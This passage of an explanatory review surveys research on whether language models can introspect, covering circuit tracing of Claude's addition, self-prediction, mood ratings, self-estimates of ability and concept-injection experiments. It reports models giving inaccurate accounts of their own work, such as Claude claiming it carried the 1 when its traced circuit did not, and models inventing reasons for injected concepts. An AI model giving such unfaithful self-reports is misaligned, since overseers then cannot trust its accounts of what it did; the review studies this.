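The claim could be true in a more modest sense. The model would need to represent the parts of the shape and their positions internally, update that representation at each step as the instructions require, and use it to find the answer. For the report to be grounded as well, changing the representation would have to change what the model says it pictured.

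Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, built a model that comes close to having such a state. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, a workspace that stores each object's position, angle and size as five numbers and its shape as another 32. In one example, a triangle is at −0.6 and a cup at 0.2, and the question is whether the triangle ends up in the cup after moving 0.8 to the right. An ordinary model could work out that −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 without representing a scene. To rule out this shortcut, Magnan and Kozlowski blocked the model's access to all earlier text when it answered, so that it had to rely on the workspace. Researchers can check whether it does by overwriting the stored objects and seeing whether the answers go wrong.

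The workspace contains no pixels, so "I pictured it" would be true of this model only in the sense of spatial imagery. Even then, the model might write this because people do, without drawing on the workspace.

Ordinary models have no built-in workspace, so researchers have to look for something similar in their activations. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that intervening on a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-VL-32B reduced its accuracy on easy, text-only mental rotation problems from 78% to 23%, about chance. Changing random directions by the same amount reduced accuracy by only 7 percentage points on average. The model evidently relies on something along that direction, but this could be information about layout rather than a picture. On harder problems, accuracy fell from 61% to 15%, which is below chance,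 so the intervention may have done more than remove spatial information. For instance, it may have stopped the model from giving usable answers.

Success with letters may also not reflect a general ability to rotate shapes. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) showed GPT-5.2 pictures of small stacks of cubes and asked which of three stacks was not a rotated version of the original. The model was right 50% of the time, compared with about 79% for people in earlier research. With a tool that rotated the stacks on command and showed the new views, it scored 50–62.5%. When the tool could also reset the stacks to a standard position, accuracy reached 97.5%, because matching stacks then looked identical.

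Since the cubes came as images, poor vision could explain some of these errors. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) avoids this problem with a plain-text version of its rotation test. The models had to predict how a string would read after a rotation, as "NOW" reads "MON" upside down. Most could read the strings, but they almost never predicted the rotated ones. A model that solved the umbrella puzzle but failed this test would probably be relying on facts about particular letters rather than rotating an image of them.

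Asking a model whether it pictured the umbrella would not show whether it did, because the model could have learned either reply from its training text. People who solve such puzzles often write that they "saw" the answer, and articles about AI often say that language models can't see anything.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. It describes the computation in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text.

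One pathway estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding something near 57 and another for adding something near 36 to something near 60. These lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel pathway deals only with the last digits, 6 and 9. One of its features works like an entry in an addition table and gives 5 as the last digit of the sum. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

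This method doesn't need a carried 1, because Claude's estimate is based on the whole numbers and already includes what the ones contribute. A child who adds column by column and forgets to carry gets 3 + 5 = 8 in the tens column and answers 85.

The researchers told Claude to answer the sum in one word and then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5, but nothing in the traced circuit corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens separately.

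### How the researchers found the circuit

A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Claude's neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to understand. To work out what the arithmetic features do, they recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one. On a chart of these sums, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as a grid, and a feature for sums near 92 as a diagonal band. They then calculated how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer, and kept the strongest connections.

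The diagram is a hypothesis because the substitute only approximates Claude, so the team tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The tens digit stayed the same, which is consistent with a separate pathway supplying the size. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

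The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. Claude used it to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labeled correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then only a partial view. It also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. It is therefore better at showing that the two pathways matter than at ruling out other influences. The researchers also traced the answer "95", not the words of the explanation, so the circuit doesn't show where the explanation came from.

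### Looking for the missing carry

If Claude had another pathway that carried the 1, its explanation would be closer to the truth. Research on other models shows how hard it is to tell whether such a pathway exists. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' internal workings, researchers looked for a carry by swapping activations between sums. They seemed to find one in the middle layers, but they had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in the pairs of sums they used. When they used random pairs, the method failed completely.

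Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, and could read carries from its activations, but this doesn't show that the model computes them. A column produces a carry when its digits, plus any carry from the column before, add up to at least 10. A linear probe can add numbers and compare the total with a threshold, so it may be computing the carry itself from the digits.

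Dalton therefore tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums in which switching an incoming carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One method of swapping activations produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the finished model, and another never did. The model may not use a carry, or it may spread the carry over more of the network than the swaps reached. Dalton also doubts that the addition circuits found so far are complete, since nobody has shown how they handle carries.

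A model's mistakes are also hard to interpret. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is too low by one as a sign that the model lost a carry, which assumes that the model otherwise adds digits correctly. But if Claude answered 85 to 36 + 59, it might instead have estimated the sum as 88 rather than 92, since 85 is the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5. So the evidence for Claude's two pathways is good, but the evidence that it doesn't carry at all is weaker.

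Dalton also found that carries play a clearer part when the model writes them down. Blocking the finished model's attention to a written step about a carry changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to randomly chosen steps. If a model writes out the schoolbook method before answering, "I carried the 1" may therefore be a fair description of what it did, although written reasoning sometimes omits a hint that influenced the answer. Claude had to answer in one word, so it had no written steps to describe.

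### Where the explanation may come from

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition from human text, separately from learning to do it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same sums but different explanations, one set describing carrying and the other rounding. If both models added with the same circuit but each gave the explanation it was trained on, the explanations would clearly come from the text.

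The general theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain themselves are theories about people. A person who relies on one may well be right, because people's minds usually work in similar ways. Claude explained its own addition by describing how people add, but its network adds differently.

Imitation explains why Claude mentioned carrying, but not why it didn't give a more accurate explanation. Information about the two pathways may never reach the parts of the network that produce explanations, or it may reach them but the model produces a familiar phrase anyway. The traced circuit fits both possibilities.

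### Did Claude think it was being asked to teach?

Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a method that the user could follow. When a teacher asks a pupil "How did you get that?", the pupil usually shows working that the teacher can check. If so, the reply is still literally false, but it is little evidence of what Claude can report about itself. This explanation resembles the proposal that people with aphantasia merely use the word "image" differently.

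The wording is some evidence against this reading. The researchers asked how Claude had got the answer, not how to add, and Claude replied in the first person and past tense. But people also normally say "I added the ones" when they show their working, so a single exchange isn't enough to establish how Claude understood the question.

In a better test, the user would tell the model that they already know how to add and want to know what happened inside the network. They could then ask about something a lesson wouldn't cover, such as whether the model had estimated the total separately from the last digit, and offer "I don't know" as an answer. If the model still described carrying, it probably wouldn't be because it had misunderstood the question.

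A correct answer would also need checking, because Anthropic published its account of the circuit in March 2025 and later models may have learned about it from their training text. Such a model might say that it estimated the total and looked up the last digit for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask about a calculation whose circuit they had traced but not yet published.

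## Whether a model knows itself better than an outside observer does

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and covers only one kind of report. The outside-observer control, which psychologists first used on people, is an easier test. For a language model, the outside observer can be a simple classifier or another model trained on thousands of the first model's answers.

### Predicting one's own answers

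*Looking Inward* describes the experiment that much of the later debate is about. Binder and colleagues asked a model hypothetical questions about its own behavior, such as what the second character of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and continue the list. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. To check the reply, the researchers gave the same model the list in a separate conversation and looked at what it wrote.

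Before any extra training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. This alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because anyone who studied the examples might learn how GPT-4o tends to answer. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same examples.

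| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so GPT-4o being the stronger model does not explain both results. More data would probably not have helped GPT-4o match Llama at predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy on that task levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

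The models' self-predictions also partly reflected answers they were less likely to give. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. When predicting that letter, a well-calibrated model should give "a" a probability of 70%. On the animal lists, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the models can't have learned the other probabilities directly from them.

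Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. The training also changed its answers to other prompts, and where it did, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that relied on a stored description of its old behaviour should have matched the old answer more often. This is some evidence that the predictions were grounded, although most of them were wrong.

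### Why the advantage disappears on longer tasks

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. A person asked for the second letter of an animal they would name can likewise think of an animal and spell it. Only they know which animal they thought of, but they may have no idea why it came to mind.

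Self-simulation would explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether they would write a positive film review, what they would name a story's main character, or how long a response would be. A network can perhaps work out one word before it replies, but not a whole review.

The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether they would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, which had learned from a record of Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training models to predict themselves also did little to improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

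As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks on which the models beat outside observers have no practical use, because it is easier to run the prompt and see what the model does. Self-reports would be more useful for long tasks, or for tendencies such as giving in to the user, but the models showed no advantage on these in the experiments.

### Stated judgements about grammar

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are very different. A Londoner will predict her own vocabulary better than a Texan can, but it would be more impressive if she also predicted it better than her twin sister could. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, including near twins that differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

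They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If a model is ten times as likely to produce $S_1$ as $S_2$, this comes to about 2.3. The other measure comes from asking the model, for instance, which sentence is better English, with "1" or "2" as the possible answers. The researchers asked with $S_1$ listed first (prompt $p_1$) and again with it listed second (prompt $p_2$), and averaged the results:

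$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{“2”}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{“1”}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

The averaging removes any general bias towards one answer. A model that always leans towards "1" might score 2 in one order and −2 in the other, for an average of 0.

The researchers then calculated how well model A's stated preferences correlated with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. If A can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities best. But they might do so even without introspection, because no other model is as similar to A as A is to itself. The researchers therefore measured the similarity of each pair of models by correlating their direct preferences, and checked whether A's stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than that similarity predicted.

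A model's stated preferences matched a near twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Models usually favored the grammatical sentence both in their answers and in their probabilities, so they evidently understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation between the two measures never rose above 0.25, even within one model. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words for a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which have no right next word, so the two measures couldn't agree on them just because both were correct.

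Song and colleagues think *Looking Inward* may have found an advantage because its models were trained to predict themselves and because it didn't control for similarity between models. Training alone can't explain the advantage, since the outside model had the same training, but the outside model's differences from the model it was predicting might. A better test would be to train a model very similar to Llama on Llama's answers.

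The grammar experiment has its own weakness, because its questions were about English rather than the model. A man who often says "between you and I" may know that it is wrong, and if asked which version is correct, he should say "between you and me", even though this misrepresents how he talks. The next-word questions were likewise about which word was the better continuation, not which one the model would produce. The results are a good reason not to treat a model's grammatical judgements as reports of its probabilities. They are weaker evidence that a model couldn't report those probabilities if clearly asked about them. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might do better.

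### Classifiers that see only the input

The outside observer can also be much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues used small classifiers to re-examine an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that tested whether models can report their own activations.

Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They found a direction in its activations that separated wrongful actions from acceptable ones, and labelled each description by whether it scored high or low along that direction. In a new conversation, the model saw some labelled descriptions and had to label others. It did well, but this doesn't show that it could read its own activations, because it could have done just as well by judging whether each action was wrong.

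To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the "wrongful" and "acceptable" labels before they looked for a direction. The new direction still gave every description a definite score, but the scores now had little relation to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

In another version, Ji-An and colleagues used the directions along which the activations varied most, regardless of what those directions meant. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, and the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

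They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. If a model is given a text in which Rome is the capital of France, its activations may favour Rome or the correct answer, Paris. The researchers sorted the strength of each belief into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Singh's classifier received only the input representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome".

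| Accuracy in predicting the strength of a belief | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, predicted by the model | 46% | 48% |
| Correct belief, predicted by the classifier | 50% | 57% |
| False belief, predicted by the model | 54% | 42% |
| False belief, predicted by the classifier | 55% | 50% |

The classifier had no information about the false claim or the model's response to it. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are.

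These ties don't prove that the models took the same shortcut. The classifier also learned from up to 450 examples, while the model had only 30. And the shuffled direction probably doesn't match any concept the model has. People couldn't report the combined activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either. The controls therefore show that the original experiments don't establish introspection, but not that the models lack it. A better test needs a state that means something to the model but that nobody could guess from the input, like the random preferences Plunkett and colleagues gave their models.

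### Models that rate their own mood and focus

Psychologists often ask people to rate their mood with a number. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tried this with models, using four pairs of concepts: sad and happy, bored and interested, distracted and focused, impulsive and planning. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics such as meal planning, with another model playing the user. After each turn, Martorell asked it to rate, for example, how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. Martorell kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

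Martorell compared each rating with a probe's score. To build the happiness probe, he had the model answer neutral questions while instructed to be happy or sad, and took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. He computed the score from the activations during the model's latest response, which preceded the rating question. A high score means that these activations resembled those produced when the model was told to be happy, but it doesn't show whether the model felt anything.

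The written ratings were of little use, because the model gave almost the same number every time. So Martorell calculated an average from the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$R = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p_i$$

A model that gives 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability will write 7 if it always picks the most likely digit, but its probability-weighted average is 7.4. The rank correlation between these averages and the probe scores, which is 1 when both put everything in the same order, was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the activations showed no reliable relation to the ratings. Steering the model towards "happy" also raised its happiness rating. Martorell concluded that small models can track their own emotive states.

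In a later version of the paper, *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi studied eight models and 100 conversations, 40 of them on topics chosen to bring out a particular state (for sadness, one topic was another rejected job application). They also adjusted the probes so that a few very large activations wouldn't dominate. Most importantly, they read the probes after the rating question as well as before it. The state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the state after it explained 13.6%. The question itself shifted the state by 3.1 standard deviations.

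So asking the question changed the state the researchers wanted to measure. A model that describes its state after the question isn't necessarily wrong, since the question was about "right now". But its rating is then little evidence about the conversation up to that point, which Martorell had hoped to monitor. Hurlburt has participants describe the moment just before the beep for a similar reason.

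The later version also adds comparison questions, such as how happy the assistant or the user seems in the conversation. The ratings were not specific to the concept in the question or to whose state it was about. A model's rating of its own happiness may therefore partly reflect the general tone of the conversation, which any reader could judge. The steering result doesn't exclude this, because steering towards "happy" could make high numbers more likely without the model registering anything about itself, much as steering towards "love" supplies the word in Lindsey's thought experiment.

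It is hard to say which change weakened the result. The strong correlations came from one model and combined all ten turns, during which its interest and its interest ratings both tended to rise. That shared rise can't fully explain the strong correlations, because those for happiness, interest and impulsivity were already between 0.52 and 0.65 in the first turn. The two versions also report different statistics. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 25% of the variation, so the drop is smaller than it looks, though still large.

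### Looking for a shared cause

Comparing a model with an outside observer can show that the model has an advantage, but not where the advantage comes from. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They found that models that reported their trained preferences accurately used more of the same parts for choosing and reporting. Their measure doesn't require anyone to read the report, so in principle it could help with reports that nobody can check.

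It isn't yet precise enough for that, because similarity scores vary widely among the accurate models. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that it isn't. A shared cause also doesn't imply privileged access, since another model could learn that Prometheus dislikes noisy hotels by watching the first model choose hotels for him.

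The same approach could test the self-simulation explanation. If a model predicts the letter "u" because it has already produced "Fuji" internally, then replacing "Fuji" with "Everest" inside the network should change the prediction to "v". If the prediction stayed the same, the model must have reached it some other way.

### Estimating one's own knowledge and abilities

A model may be able to predict what it would answer without being able to predict whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions like those in training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked their consistency (how strongly they favoured one answer). For example, a model that always named Sydney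 as the capital of Australia would be confident even though it was wrong.

How consistently a model answers a question is still a fact about the model, and self-simulation could explain how the model knows it. An outsider could measure it by asking the same question 20 times. If the model gets equally good information from a single run, that might count as introspection under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which compares the model only with outsiders who use no more computation than it does.

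Models can also underestimate what they know. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know, where chance was about 27%. If these figures describe the same set of facts, GPT-5 was right about nearly everything it claimed to know. Its correct answers on the facts it disclaimed make up about 38% of all facts (61% of 62%), which leaves another 38% for the facts it claimed. So its claims separated facts it knew well from facts it knew less well, but it applied a very strict standard for "knowing".

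When Nie told models to answer as if it were an earlier date, most of their claims to know the outcome disappeared, but their accuracy stayed the same. The models had presumably adjusted their claims to fit the instruction, since their knowledge hadn't changed.

Models are worse still at describing themselves in general. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the usual hidden instructions that contain the answer. They could identify their family, such as Claude, but not their version or whether they were one of its larger or smaller models. This reveals little about introspection, because a version name is a label a company chooses, and a model can't find it by looking inward, just as a person can't find their blood type that way.

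The models' estimates of their abilities are more revealing, since models could in principle learn about their abilities from their own performance. Variengien asked the models to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to the one the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave itself. When Variengien let the models use the web and write code to test themselves, they hardly changed their estimates. They made most of the changes because they worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later model.

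Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and suggests that models base their beliefs about themselves on what their training text says about older models, rather than on the hard tasks they have solved. In this respect they resemble Jane, who was badly wrong about how often she talked to herself despite a lifetime of her own experience. An outside observer with a table of benchmark scores would have described these models more accurately than they described themselves.

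## Whether a model notices a concept planted in its activations

When a model rates its own happiness or estimates its own benchmark score, a researcher needs a separate way to check the answer, and that check may be unreliable. Lindsey avoided this problem by planting a concept in a model's activations, so he already knew the right answer when he asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model reads the same text either way, so an outsider who sees only that text can do no better than guess whether a concept was planted.

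### How concept injection works

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of steering. He used 50 random words, such as "bread" and "secrecy". For each one, he gave the model a short prompt, such as "Tell me about bread", and recorded its activations at one layer just before it began to reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common. If $a_c$ stands for the activations for concept $c$, the concept vector is

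$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}$$

As in other steering, he then added $\alpha v_c$ to the activations at a chosen layer while the model was processing a different text.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations are (4, 1) for "bread" and average (1, 1) for other words, the concept vector is the difference, (3, 0). Injecting it at a strength $\alpha$ of 2 changes activations of (2, 5) to (8, 5).

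In the main experiment, the model read a message from a researcher who claimed to be able to inject "thoughts" into its mind. The researcher then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and lasted until the model finished answering.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by noticing that it had just written an odd word. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

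### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. A false-alarm rate above 3% would very probably have produced at least one such claim, so they weren't claiming detections at random.

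Most trials still failed. Claude usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. With "vegetables" injected at high strength, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes it said that it detected nothing but then revealed the concept, as in "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Claude also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that Claude had noticed the injected concept. Training after the basic text-prediction stage seems to matter too. Models without it raised many false alarms, and none named injected concepts more often than it raised a false alarm.

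Even when a model answers successfully, it may invent part of the answer. Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment can test only whether Claude detected an injection and named the concept.

### Disowning a word

Users can write the beginning of Claude's reply for it. Lindsey used this feature to test whether Claude can tell its own words from words someone else wrote for it. He showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident.

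Lindsey then repeated the experiment with the "bread" vector added to Claude's activations for the sentence before the forced answer. Claude now disowned the word less often and made up reasons why it had thought of bread. Johansson's participants similarly explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect on Claude, and injecting "bread" only after the forced answer did not have a similar effect.

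Claude's answer therefore depended on activations from before the forced word, and on which concept Lindsey had added to them. Claude could do this without remembering its intentions, by checking whether a word fits what came before. The injection would then make "bread" seem to fit. This experiment worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, which was not the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for such tasks rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

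### Noticing that something is odd without knowing what

Lindsey scored a model as failing if it noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing and naming separately. They tested Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models with publicly available weights, on Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more.

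| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates average over several strengths and leave out incoherent answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 20%. Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%, but that is still far below its detection rate.

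When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the planted concept was. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "oven" for "bread". The most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama was "apple". Qwen may use it as a default, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when told to name a word. Llama almost never says "apple" when told to name a word, and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain why it guessed "apple" so often.

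They argue that the models detect only that something is unusual, and that the steering itself leads them to name the correct concept. A model steered towards "bread" tends to talk about bread, whether or not it has recognised anything about its own state. Lindsey had also remarked that naming the concept is unsurprising once a model has noticed the injection.

The timing of the answers supports this explanation. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while correct names came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers. We would expect this if Qwen gives a default guess unless the steering has time to push it towards the right word.

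Lederman and Mahowald also made the concept word visible by having the model acknowledge the instructions with "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model reported an injection when the word appeared without one.

In another experiment, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it at middle or late layers. At earlier layers (20 to 40), stopping the injection didn't significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Steering during the answer therefore can't be the only reason Qwen named the right concept, although steering before the answer may have had lasting effects that Qwen didn't recognise as such.

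Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to people as Nisbett and Wilson described them, who can detect that something is odd but invent an account of what it is. For example, someone may come home, sense that the kitchen has changed, and blame a new kettle when a flatmate has moved the clock. The comparison fits the models' invented names better than their detection, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who favoured the right-most stockings, didn't notice that anything unusual had influenced them.

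### A general tendency to say yes

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Claude might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the concept, so Lindsey tried another version of the prompt that told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded on 18% of trials.

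Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes" either. When asked whether penguins live at the North Pole, Qwen answered yes only 0.1% of the time with a concept injected. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it answered yes 22.7% of the time, perhaps for the same reason it guessed "apple".

But Qwen said yes more readily when a false claim came with the same kind of introduction as the injection question. In one version, a researcher told Qwen that it would have hands and be able to feel them on half of the trials. At one layer and strength, injecting an unrelated concept led it to report feeling hands 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it agreed with either false claim, so a bias toward saying yes explains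 only some of the detections.

A harder control was to show the injected model a conversation with another model and ask whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. The injected model had no evidence about this, but at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did about itself. At some early layers it answered yes much less often about the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this difference as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They have since lost confidence in that reading, because the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it rarely reported an injection at those layers either.

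Qwen answered yes far more often to a short prompt about another model than to the long one, though the rate was often still lower than when it was asked about itself. Some of these answers may not come from a bias, because a model that detects something odd could attribute it to the model described in the prompt.

### Raised entropy

Injection could also raise the entropy of a model's answers by spreading probability more evenly over them. A model that normally gives "no" a very high probability would then answer "yes" more often without having detected anything. Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* tested this explanation on 14 open models.

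Counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey did, can miss such an effect. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and $d$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". At a temperature of 1,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, $d$ might be −10. An injection that adds 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%, which nobody would notice in a few hundred trials. If $d$ is −2 for the question about injected thoughts, the same injection raises the probability from 12% to 73%. So a model could seem to detect injections even though the injection added the same amount to $d$ for both questions.

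Sridharan therefore compared the changes in $d$. On average across the models, injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions, but the models differed widely. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, answers to the question about injected thoughts moved further towards "yes" by 4.14, while in one with 32 billion, answers to the factual questions moved further by 2.83. Sridharan found that the size of the change depended largely on the model's initial confidence, since injection tended to pull $d$ towards zero from either side.

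If so, injection should also make models less sure of true statements. When Sridharan asked whether the Earth is round, several models moved towards "no", but others moved further towards "yes". Sridharan calls the results very mixed.

Pulling $d$ towards zero can raise the probability of "yes" to 50%, but no higher. Yet some of Claude's claimed detections came at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because Claude wasn't limited to a one-word answer, but something besides lost confidence probably contributed to those detections.

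In another test, Sridharan injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", then asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models shifted significantly more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the question. Raised entropy would explain this, but so would an ability, proposed by Lederman and Mahowald, to detect that something is odd without knowing what.

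Sridharan also left the injection on while the models answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before the model answered, so the vector couldn't disturb the answer directly or put the concept's name into it. One of the team defended this procedure in a comment on Sridharan's post. The model usually denied any injection, but its internal scores still carried information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it, since the effects of steering can last after it stops.

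### When a prompt plants the concept

A model that detects something unusual may not be detecting a change to its activations in particular. In Lindsey's experiment, "something is odd" and "someone has altered my activations" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

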